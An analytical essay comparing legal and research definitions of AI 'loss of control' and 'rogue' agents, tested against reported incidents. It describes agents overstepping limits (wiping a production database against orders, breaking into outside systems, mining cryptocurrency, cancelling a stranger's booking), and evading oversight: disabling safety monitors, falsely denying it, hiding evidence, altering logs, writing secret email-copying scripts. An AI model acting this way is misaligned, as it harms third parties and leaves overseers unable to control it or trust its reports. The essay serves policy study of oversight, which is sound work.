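Legislators and companies borrow from the definitions in expert reports, though these aren't binding. The 2025 International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as general-purpose AI running "outside of anyone's control", with "no clear path" to regaining it. The 2025 Singapore Consensus uses nearly the same words but refers to "human control" and to advanced systems such as artificial general intelligence. Under both definitions, an agent that someone can stop by switching off its server is still under control.

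The United Nations' scientific panel on AI presented its first report in September 2026. According to Hindustan Times, the panel describes loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This definition is closer to the EU's wording than to that of the two consensus documents of 2025, because it could include a temporary loss of control.

Research organisations have also defined loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the think tank RAND, defines it as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues include the operator's inability to reverse unwanted outcomes, so under their definition stopping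 the AI may not be enough to restore control.

| Text | What must fail | Is harm necessary? | Must recovery be impossible? | Whose control counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Directing, modifying or shutting down | No | No | Humans' |
| State laws, on reportable loss of control | "Control", which they leave undefined | Yes, death or injury | No | Unstated |
| State laws, on catastrophic risk | Control that the model evades | No, but there must be a risk of very large harm | No | The developer's or user's |
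| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Following instructions, rules or goals, or keeping oversight and shutdown intact | Apparently only for unpredictable behaviour | No | Designers' and operators' |
| International AI Safety Report 2025 | All control | No | Nearly, since there must be no clear path back | Anyone's |
| Singapore Consensus 2025 | All control | No | Nearly, since there must be no clear path back | Humans' |
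| UN scientific panel | Directing, constraining or stopping | No | No | Humans' |
| Somani and colleagues | Oversight that constrains the AI | Yes, or at least unintended consequences | No | Humans' |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Preventing, constraining or reverting outcomes | Yes, or at least unwanted outcomes | For the operator, yes | The operator's |

The last column matters if someone steals a model. A thief who runs it on her own computers may control it fully. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, that wouldn't be loss of control, because someone still controls the model. The model isn't evading its developer either, since the thief took it. The state laws deal with theft separately, by requiring a report if unauthorised access to a model's weights leads to death or injury.

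A workable definition also has to specify whose instruction takes priority when the people in charge of an agent disagree. Suppose a publisher orders her agent to print a story she knows to be false, and the agent refuses because its developer trained it not to spread lies. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the refusal counts as loss of control because the agent acted contrary to an operator's instruction. Obeying would also have counted, because the agent would have broken a rule set by its developer.

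### Why missing owners fall outside most definitions

Most of these texts are about directing or stopping an AI system. A few, such as California's clause on deceiving a developer's monitors, also cover observing what it does. None covers whether anyone can trace an agent to a person accountable for it.

The newsletter agent therefore doesn't fit easily into any of these definitions once the publisher's company has dissolved. The EU's wording doesn't clearly apply, because the developer can still change the model and the cloud company can still switch off the server. Although its owner is gone, the agent doesn't meet the International AI Safety Report's condition of being "outside of anyone's control", because the cloud company can still stop it. The agent also isn't evading its developer or user, because neither is trying to control it.

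The state laws come closest to covering unwatched or ownerless agents in another part of their definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model that acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". But the model's conduct must be a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. It must also risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An ownerless newsletter that ruins one shipping line with a false story is unlikely to meet either condition.

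The state laws also put their duties on developers. From January 2027, large developers that operate in Illinois will have to file their business names, beneficial owners and contact points with the state, so an outsider will know whom to ask about a model. The law doesn't require a similar filing from the person who starts an agent. The publisher could dissolve her company and leave the agent online without breaking any of these laws.

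Nuclear regulators use the term more broadly. Stix and colleagues reviewed definitions of loss of control in other industries and found that in the nuclear sector it can mean a runaway chain reaction or the loss of licensed radioactive material. Lost material may be behaving as expected, but the licence holder no longer has it. A similar definition for AI would cover an agent whose owner nobody could find, even if the agent had never disobeyed anyone.

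### The agent that wiped a database

In 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit wiped an entire production database, the live data that a business runs on, after its user had explicitly told it not to make any changes. Stix and colleagues use the case to show how much the definitions differ. The EU's wording can cover the incident because the user couldn't reliably direct the agent, but the International AI Safety Report's wording can't, because regaining control was simple.

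The EU's definition, "losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down", could mean losing any one of these abilities or all three. It covers the case only on the first reading, because the user had failed to direct the agent but could still shut it down. The UN panel's wording, as Hindustan Times gives it, has the same ambiguity. According to the European Commission, companies that signed the Code have set up a taskforce with the EU's AI Office to apply the Code consistently. The taskforce would be a sensible place to settle which reading is right.

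Stix and colleagues accept that the EU's wording, read literally, could include the wiped database, but they doubt that its drafters meant it to. Their first reason is that the detailed scenarios they found in the research literature all involve much greater harm. Their second is that the Code lists loss of control as a "systemic risk", which must have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, and the loss of one company's database falls far short of that.

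The argument from the Code is stronger because it relies on the Code's own text rather than on what other people have written. Even so, the Code defines loss of control as a risk that developers must assess, not as a type of incident. A developer can learn from the wiped database without calling it a loss of control. The Code lists "misalignment with human intent" and "lack of performance reliability" among the tendencies that can lead to systemic risks, and an agent that deletes data against orders is evidence of at least one of them.

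In the United States, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill would clearly cover the incident, because the agent acted contrary to its instructions. The state laws wouldn't require a report, because nobody was injured and a property loss would have to exceed $1 billion. Intangible property, which may include data, counts toward that loss.

Stix and colleagues also mention OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser. A user asked it to find the cheapest option for a purchase, and it bought the item without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to seek consent first. The definitions give the same results here as for the database. A definition based only on disobedience can't distinguish an unwanted purchase from the possible loss of a company's records.

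### Apollo's three degrees

Stix and colleagues propose separating such cases by degree. A Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the main example. They place the wiped database and the unwanted purchase under Deviation, which they don't count as loss of control.

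They derived the three degrees from scenarios in existing research. They reviewed 130 works by academics, think tanks and government agencies, looking for passages that explained in detail how an AI system could cause a particular outcome. They kept a scenario if it fitted the definition in the EU Code, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the International AI Safety Report or the Singapore Consensus. This left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic cost. They found existing estimates for the same or a very similar event for six of these, and made rough calculations for the other six.

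Four of the 12 scenarios end in human extinction. The others are two engineered pandemics, two failures of critical infrastructure, a war, a cyberattack, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation. The paper acknowledges that the extinction scenarios may be over-represented because extinction is unusually easy to put a price on.

The line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control comes from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks. In that assessment, a cyberattack on data counted as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in economic losses, about $1.4 billion after inflation. California's threshold for catastrophic property damage is similar, at $1 billion. The assessment's threshold was only $100 million for earthquakes, floods and attacks on physical infrastructure, so a lower line would also have been defensible.

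To plot the scenarios, Stix and colleagues converted each cost into a score from 0 to 100 with the formula

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴),

where 5.5 × 10¹⁴ dollars, or $550 trillion, is their figure for extinction. Because the scale is logarithmic, every tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points. The threshold of $1.4 billion scores 62. The cheapest of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion and scores 71, so nothing in the sample falls below the threshold or even very close to it.

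Stix and colleagues infer that researchers don't use "loss of control" for smaller events, but their evidence is thin. They chose works that consider the implications of future AI progress, and someone who writes a detailed scenario about the future is more likely to describe a pandemic than a deleted database. The sample shows which outcomes worry researchers most, but researchers might still apply the term to smaller ones.

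### One estimate for two axes

The graph has two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing further harm and to interrupt the harm already under way. Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for both, so every scenario has two identical scores and lies on the diagonal. The graph therefore can't show an event that is severe but brief, or one that is minor but hard to stop.

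Suppose a trading agent causes $5 billion of losses in one minute and then stops. It would score 66 for both severity and persistence, although there is nothing left to interrupt. The July attack on Hugging Face is closer to the opposite case. If it cost the two companies $20 million (an invented figure), it would score about 50 on both axes and count as a Deviation, a category described as "relatively easy to contain". That description is hard to reconcile with the fact that OpenAI was still finding running versions of the model ten days after its alert.

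Stix and colleagues acknowledge the shortcut in a footnote, explaining that a separate economic figure for persistence is hard to calculate, particularly because the scenarios seldom give any detail about it. They also argue that events which take longer to interrupt usually cost more, and cite research on blackouts, heatwaves, recessions and banking crises. They call severity and persistence "quasi-equivalent" only for the scenarios on the graph.

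That is a fair defence of the 12 points, since extinction is as severe and permanent as anything can be, and an engineered pandemic is likely to be both deadly and hard to stop. But it also means that the graph provides no evidence for treating persistence as a separate dimension. In practice, the graph ranks events by cost and draws two lines across the ranking. The three degrees may still be useful, since their definitions mention containment as well as damage, but anyone applying them to a real incident would have to judge the two separately. Stix and colleagues invite others to find better measures and suggest health or wellbeing for severity. A reasonable start for persistence would be the time from the first attempt to stop an agent until its last effect.

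The taxonomy is more useful for naming degrees of loss of control than for measuring them. Apollo Research's summary of the paper, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), calls the taxonomy approximate and recommends different legal obligations for each degree.

### Early warning or fewer false alarms?

A broad definition can give people time to act. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026 that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them. No one was harmed and there was nothing to recover from, so the narrow definitions don't cover the case, but a developer would want to know that its agents do this. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose watching for seven warning signs, including deception, self-preservation and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. Their scale has a level for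 signs that have appeared in research but not yet in ordinary use.

Narrow definitions can also delay reports until they are too late to help. If a company had to tell the government only once there was "no clear path to regaining control", the government would hear about the problem when it could do least about it. The injury condition in the state laws also makes reporting depend partly on luck. If two agents escape from tests in the same way, but one reaches a statistics portal and the other reaches a hospital and a patient dies, only the second escape clearly requires a report, even though both reveal the same problem with the tests.

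The case for a narrow definition is that, as Stix and colleagues worry, calling minor failures "loss of control" could make people sceptical when a serious case comes along. Britain's Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted an average of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, according to Hindustan Times. Under the International AI Safety Report's narrower definition, loss of control has probably never occurred.

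How much false alarms matter depends on what a regulator has to do about each one. Spending two hours on each of those 340 incidents would take 680 hours a month, or between four and five full-time staff. A government could hire that many people, but it couldn't send an emergency team to 11 incidents a day, or shut down a widely used model whenever an agent bought something without permission.

A definition should therefore be broader when the duty it triggers is less burdensome. The EU's wording suits a duty to assess risks in advance, since a false alarm means some extra analysis for a company. An emergency power to shut down models needs a definition closer to Bounded loss of control, with evidence that an agent is doing serious damage or will be hard to contain. A reporting duty falls between the two. California's clause on deception is a good model for it because it can apply before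 anyone gets hurt, though a developer has a lot of room to argue that its own case didn't materially increase the risk.

Somani and colleagues found that in 2025 no clear thresholds existed for when a loss-of-control incident should lead to an emergency response, and asked governments and developers to agree on a shared definition. A single definition would be hard to use for every purpose, but a shared scale might work if someone other than the developer graded each incident. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff thought they didn't need to stop the test, and under almost any scale they would have chosen one of the lowest levels. If a rule had required them to report what they had seen and left the grading to the regulator, it wouldn't have depended on how serious they thought the incident was.

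## Which agents should be called rogue

Legislators write about loss of control, but headlines more often mention "rogue" agents, a term people use inconsistently. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken into outsiders' systems during tests. RMIT University's *Anthropic’s Claude hacks outside companies* blames OpenAI's incident on "rogue ChatGPT agents", but says only that Anthropic's model "gained unauthorised access" to three organisations. A reader might conclude that only OpenAI's agents had gone rogue.

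### The competing criteria

**Potential for catastrophe.** Yoshua Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) calls an autonomous AI system "potentially rogue" if it could behave in ways that would be catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. A well-behaved system can meet this definition, because it depends on what the system could do. That is its main advantage, since a government trying to prevent a catastrophe has to act before one happens. The definition also covers an AI that obeys a genocidal owner, which Bengio considers the simplest scenario to understand. But it can't be used to determine whether a particular agent has already gone rogue.

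Bengio also argues that a superintelligent AI with goals of its own would be potentially rogue unless those goals strictly included the well-being of humanity. If people asked it to fix climate change, for example, it might design a virus to kill people, because humans are the main obstacle. This suggests calling an agent rogue if its goals conflict with people's goals. That criterion makes sense for an AI far more powerful than people, because even a slight conflict could do enormous harm, but it is much too broad for ordinary agents. Any agent that bids for the last seat on a flight has a goal that conflicts with the other bidders' goals.

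**Departure from intended behaviour.** OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, included "Rogue Agents" in its list for AI agents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) summarises the entry as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action" and gives the Replit agent that wiped a database as an example. *Rogue agents*, a lesson on the same risk from the security company Snyk, describes malicious or compromised agents that deviate from their intended function or authorised scope and act harmfully, deceptively or parasitically.

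A security team can apply this criterion without knowing what went wrong inside the agent. According to PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, an attacker may have triggered the change, but the agent is rogue because of how it acts afterwards. Snyk adds that each action may look reasonable on its own. If the newsletter agent gave one shipping line increasingly favourable coverage, each article might follow the rules, but comparing a year's issues with the publisher's instructions would reveal the change.

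It is hard to decide whose intention counts, because the publisher, her subscribers and the model's developer may all want different things from the agent. And if any departure from what was intended makes an agent rogue, the term also covers agents that only have a bug.

METR calls a deployment rogue when a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. An investigator can often settle this by finding out who started the agents and who knew about them, without guessing at a motive. This definition suits a company that runs thousands of legitimate agents and wants to find the ones that shouldn't be there. However, it could include a forgotten copy that does nothing harmful and would exclude an authorised agent that attacks a hospital.

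**No one in control.** An agent could be called rogue when humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop it, which is how the UN scientific panel describes loss of control. This definition identifies the cases where outside help is most needed, because an owner who can shut an agent down doesn't need an emergency team. Read strictly, though, it covers very few agents today, since almost all agents stop when someone turns off the computer they run on.

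The word "rogue" could also be reserved for agents that act to avoid being detected, corrected, traced or stopped. Britain's AI Security Institute came close to this view when it singled out deception in its July tests. According to Anadolu, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos impersonated real people to get into a service and then tried to hide the evidence. The Institute said it had never seen such risks so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. The argument for this criterion is that an owner can usually deal with a merely disobedient agent by watching it and switching it off, but evasion interferes with both.

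Evasion is also hard to prove. CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes two cases from October 2026. OpenAI had told one agent not to send messages on a workplace chat app, and the agent switched off safety alerts meant for the security team. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it hadn't. OpenAI could not yet say whether the models were following instructions too zealously or tended to evade monitoring. Overzealousness could explain the first case, since an alert is a kind of message. It explains the false denial less well, although agents often misreport their work by mistake.

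### Six test cases

The ownerless newsletter is the simplest case. The publisher's company has dissolved, but subscriptions still cover the bills, and the agent keeps sending shipping news as she instructed.

An agent that obeys a criminal is his tool and should not be called rogue, although the security company Trend Micro uses the term "malicious rogues" for AI that people design to attack. Suppose a thief tells an agent to break into small firms' bank accounts, and it does exactly what he wants and stops when he tells it to. There may already be real examples. Taiwan reported that an AI-assisted attack from overseas had targeted its government agencies in July. Researchers said that several agents found and exploited weaknesses and changed tactics when they met obstacles. According to Anadolu, the researchers called the operation "near-autonomous". If somebody ordered the attack, those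 agents were following instructions and were not rogue.

#### The Pilates booking

The agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking belonged to Andrew Bird, head of AI at an Australian firm, according to The Indian Express' *An AI agent was asked to book a gym class* (2026). He was using OpenClaw with Anthropic's Claude to book classes that filled up quickly. The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, which draws on reporting by Australia's ABC, says the agent first found a way to book months further ahead than the gym allowed.

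Bird was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It told him that it had tried cancelling the first person's reservation, which had worked, and that he was now third. He told it to undo the change, but it couldn't. The gym's software let customers cancel other people's reservations but not make reservations for them, so only the stranger could rejoin the list, at the back. Nobody appears to have contacted the stranger. Bird had the agent draft an email reporting the flaw to the software company, and he approved it.

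Accounts differ on whether the agent cancelled the reservation before or after Bird asked to move up. The Next Web says before, while The Indian Express and Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) say after. The agent's message that he had moved up "already" fits either version. The order matters because the security researcher Florian Roth has argued that Bird invited the trouble by asking for something no legitimate feature could do, an argument that fails if the agent cancelled the reservation before he asked.

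#### Anthropic's evaluations

Hindustan Times summarises four incidents, disclosed by Anthropic between July and September 2026, in which the company had mistakenly connected models to the internet during cybersecurity evaluations. An early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort, failed, and then got into an outsider's system and read a user's personal information. Opus 4.7 was meant to attack a made-up company but found a real one with a similar name, copied its customers' data and erased records. An internal research model broke into accounts unrelated to its test, then stopped. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ended up on real systems.

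These agents were supposed to attack something. At least one seems to have followed its instructions fairly closely but attacked the wrong company, which had a name similar to the target's.

#### Mining cryptocurrency in training

In December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an agent built on an Alibaba model, reported that it had tried to mine cryptocurrency during training. They first suspected an ordinary break-in because of security alerts, but then found that their own agent was responsible. It had also opened a connection from the training system to an outside computer.

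PJ Media's *Cases of AI Agents 'Freeing Themselves' and Going Rogue* quotes the research paper as saying that no prompt had asked for either. The researchers concluded that neither was necessary for the assigned work. The mining diverted computing power from training and made training more expensive. It did nothing for the person who had set the task, whereas Bird's agent at least got him closer to his class. The researchers tightened the agent's restrictions and changed its training.

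#### The unused email scripts

The agent in OpenAI's November disclosure did the least, since it wrote scripts for secretly copying outgoing email but never ran them. According to Hindustan Times, it wrote them after its context, the text it was working from, was reset. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the behaviour came from a safety measure. It had trained models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads.

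### How the criteria classify them

| Case | Could cause a catastrophe | Departed from intended behaviour | Ran without knowledge or permission | Nobody could control it | Evaded control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownerless newsletter | No | No | Unclear | No | No |
| Criminal's obedient agent | Only if it is very powerful | Not from the criminal's intentions | No | No | Only by victims and police |
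| Pilates booking agent | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Not shown | Yes | No | No | Not shown |
| Alibaba-affiliated agent | Not shown | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| OpenAI's email scripts | Not shown | Yes | No | No | Not yet, since it never ran them |

Departure from intended behaviour is the only criterion that clearly classifies any of the agents as rogue, and it does so in four very different cases. One agent took a stranger's place on a waiting list, while another deleted a real company's records. The criterion also classifies Anthropic's agents as rogue, even though people had connected them to the internet by mistake. It ignores the cause of the behaviour, which is sensible for a security team that has to stop an intrusion, but a court needs to know the cause.

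It is unclear whether the newsletter counts as a rogue deployment under METR's definition, because the publisher gave her permission when her company still existed. Whether that permission ended with the company is a legal question. METR didn't need to answer it because it was studying agents inside AI companies. The Alibaba-affiliated agent doesn't count because its researchers had started it, although they hadn't authorised the mining. If it had set up a running copy of itself on the outside computer, that copy would have been a rogue deployment.

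Someone kept some control over the agent in all six cases. The cloud company can switch off the newsletter, the thief can stop his agent, and the owners of the other four could intervene once they noticed. So the ownerless newsletter is not clearly rogue by any of the five criteria, even though it leaves an injured shipping line with nobody to sue.

Other cases would give different results. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would get at least a partial "yes" for evasion, since some of them altered records of their own actions.

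### The case against the word

Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* covers incidents involving American government websites, where agents were mostly looking for information and tried other routes when the usual ones failed. It points out that "going rogue" doesn't mean that the models became conscious or independently decided to attack governments, although the word "rogue" suggests that an agent has rebelled.

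Calling an agent rogue can also excuse companies. "The agent went rogue" leaves out the people involved, such as whoever connected Anthropic's tests to the internet, or the programmer who forgot to check who was cancelling a gym reservation. If the public comes to think of such incidents as escapes, the company that ran the agent looks like another victim.

This is a good reason to distrust the word "rogue" in a company's press release, but it doesn't show that the word always excuses the company. Newspapers call a bank employee who hides unauthorised trades a "rogue trader", and the bank still bears the losses and may have to explain to a regulator why nobody was supervising him. People understand that the trader and the bank can both be at fault. The word is more likely to excuse a company when it describes an AI agent, because the agent can't share the blame, and if the company isn't responsible,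 perhaps nobody is.

Replacing the word "rogue" doesn't help much. OpenAI prefers "model misalignment", which Outlook India explains as behaviour that departs from what the system was intended or authorised to do. This is a calmer term for almost the same criterion as OWASP's. It covers both an agent that used credentials it had found online to read public census data and one that apparently tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. It also draws attention to the model, even when a badly configured test is at fault.

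More specific terms are better. The Australian Signals Directorate's notice on the gym case (ASD, 2026) describes "specification gaming", in which an agent finds a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended. The term fits Bird's agent well but not the cryptocurrency mining, which achieved no objective that anyone had set.

#### Thickstun, Schneier and Russell

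Thickstun is cautious about "rogue AI", partly because, as he told Anadolu, the science-fiction scenario in which an AI rapidly becomes more intelligent until humans can no longer control it does not seem to have happened. He also suspects companies of using alarming incidents as a "sales pitch", because a system that sounds dangerous also sounds capable. He thinks OpenAI could benefit from regulations that put the major companies at the centre of oversight.

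*AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier, 2026) treats the gym booking as a real instance of what Schneier used to present as a hypothetical, a genie that grants a wish exactly as stated but with a result the person didn't want. Schneier agrees with Thickstun that the agents aren't malicious, but rejects his suspicion that the incidents are publicity. Similar behaviour has appeared in other tests, including those of Britain's AI Security Institute, which doesn't sell models. The Medicare breach is also unlikely to have been publicity, because it forced OpenAI to apologise at a parliamentary hearing. Thickstun's suspicion is more plausible for the gym story, because Bird works in the AI business and the gym's software company won't discuss the details.

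The computer scientist Stuart Russell went further in November 2026, when he told a summit organised by Hindustan Times that significant loss-of-control events were already happening. He said that OpenAI had lost control of a big part of its own computing infrastructure, and that the same kind of thing could easily occur in financial markets. Yet his explanation of the Hugging Face attack resembles Thickstun's account of such incidents. Russell said that people asked the agents to do well in an exam, and the agents decided to steal information to do so.

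Their disagreement therefore seems to be mostly about how much control people have to lose before an agent should be called rogue. Thickstun's comparison is with an AI that nobody can ever bring back under control, whereas Russell counts a temporary loss of control over some of one company's computers. Evidence on whether incidents get harder to stop as models improve would help decide between them. If better-isolated tests and faster responses stop most incidents, they will look like ordinary security failures, but if each generation of agents takes longer to halt, Russell's broader use of the term will have been a useful warning.

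### Blame, emergencies and forecasts

People may want the word "rogue" to help them judge at least three different things: who is to blame, whether to call an emergency team, or how likely a future catastrophe is.

Blame depends on what people asked for, what they could have foreseen and who could have prevented the harm. An agent's departure from intended behaviour is relevant because an owner is plainly responsible for what she ordered, but she may also be responsible for something she didn't order. Calling an agent rogue doesn't rule out any of the possible defendants. In the gym case, the Australian lawyer Hayden Delaney, quoted by The Next Web, lists the user, the designer of the agent software, the model's developer and even the operator of the faulty booking system.

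An emergency team needs to find out within minutes whether the agent is still doing harm, who can stop it and whether an order to stop is likely to work. Knowing whether anyone is in control helps most, and METR's criterion helps when a company finds agents it can't account for. Evidence of evasion should change the response, because the team can no longer rely on the agent's report that it has stopped. The team doesn't need to know whether the agent was malicious, and it should treat an agent that obeys a thief as urgently as a disobedient one.

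Someone forecasting a catastrophe wants to know what agents might do later with greater abilities. Bengio made his criterion for this purpose, and near misses are some of the evidence. OpenAI's email scripts harmed nobody, so there was no emergency and little to blame anyone for. They still matter to a forecaster because, as far as OpenAI has disclosed, an agent wrote them without an attacker's help.

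No single threshold can serve all these purposes, because which agents matter most depends on the purpose. The thief's agent is more urgent than the unused scripts, so an emergency threshold should include the agent and exclude the scripts. A forecaster who studies how often agents misbehave on their own needs the reverse, since the thief's agent shows only that it will obey a thief. If one threshold included both, emergency teams would have to respond to scripts that nobody ran, and if it included neither, they would miss a robbery.

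The purposes also require different amounts of proof. Suppose an agent switched off its monitor, and there is a 10% chance that it did so to evade monitoring. That chance could be high enough to justify a decision for one purpose but too low for another.

- Pausing the agent costs $1,000, and an evading agent would do $100,000 of damage if it kept running. The expected damage is 0.1 × $100,000 = $10,000, so the owner should pause it. She should do so at any probability above 1%.
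- A civil court usually asks whether something is more likely than not. At 10%, it should not find that the agent was evading control, though it might still find the owner careless.
- A forecaster doesn't need a yes or a no. If there are 50 such cases with a 10% chance each, she should expect about five to be real evasion. If she counted only cases above 50%, she would record none.

Labels already influence how companies handle incidents. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that OpenAI treated the Hugging Face attack as a traditional security incident because it affected the security of OpenAI and others. OpenAI says it investigated immediately and disclosed the incident the next day. It treated its agents' use of a German wiki as misalignment, and later acknowledged that it needed to expand its practices for disclosing misalignment.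 OpenAI also says the industry has no clear standard for reporting unexpected behaviour in training, evaluation or use. Until there is one, companies can largely choose how to label an incident and therefore how much to disclose.

### One threshold or a profile

The great advantage of a single threshold is that everyone can know in advance what follows from crossing it. In September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway announced a declaration that calls for mandatory testing before release, Hindustan Times reports. Under their proposal, a system that failed safety and control benchmarks could not legally enter the market. A regulator has to either admit a model to the market or keep it out, so it needs to set a threshold somewhere.

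The alternative is to report separate figures for an agent's observability, steerability, interruptibility and attributability. India's central bank proposed something similar in draft guidance of June 2026. It would have financial firms classify models by factors such as their autonomy and the actions they can take, and be able to override, suspend or deactivate them. Firms could use these powers without first deciding whether a model was "rogue".

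The strongest objection to the single threshold is that it gives the same label to agents that need different remedies. An ownerless agent needs someone to take charge of it, and an evading agent needs an off switch it can't reach. Neither ranks clearly below the other in the newsletter scores. The label may also stay the same when control improves, such as when a company cuts its detection delay from eight days to one hour but still can't steer its agents.

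A profile has a different weakness: it doesn't include a rule for when to act. Four figures are of little use to a tired employee at night unless somebody has decided beforehand which of them should make her stop the test. OpenAI's on-call staff had an alert in June and still let the test run, and more detail could have given them more to argue about.

An agent can also score well on control while doing harm. On the scale from 0 to 2, the thief's agent scores 2 for observability, steerability and interruptibility, because the thief can see what it does, direct it and stop it. Only its 0 for attributability is a sign of a problem. Bird's agent scores almost as well as a supervised one, since it told him within minutes what it had done, but the stranger still lost a place on the list. A profile therefore has to include who holds the control and what harm the agent has done.

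The two approaches work better together. A company could record the full profile and set a separate threshold for each decision. It might pause any agent that switches off a monitor, call in outside help if it can't halt an agent within ten minutes, and report every case of possible concealment, including those that did no damage. The ten-minute limit would be somewhat arbitrary, but staff could follow it, and an outsider could check whether they had.

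If no legal duty or emergency response depends on the word "rogue", its meaning matters less and can be fairly narrow. The word is best reserved for agents that act to evade the people entitled to control them. Unwatched and ownerless agents already have names that describe what they lack, and a thief's agent is a tool in a crime. The words "entitled to" are needed because a stolen agent that secretly alerted the police would be evading the thief, but nobody would want to call it rogue.

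By this definition, none of the six cases is clearly rogue. The agent that removed its monitor and then denied it would be a suspected case until there is better evidence of why it did so. Some people will find the definition too restrictive, since an agent that deletes a company's records by mistake can do more damage than one that hides a small purchase. Whether or not the agent is called rogue, the company's customers need someone to stop it and restore the data without waiting for investigators to establish a motive.
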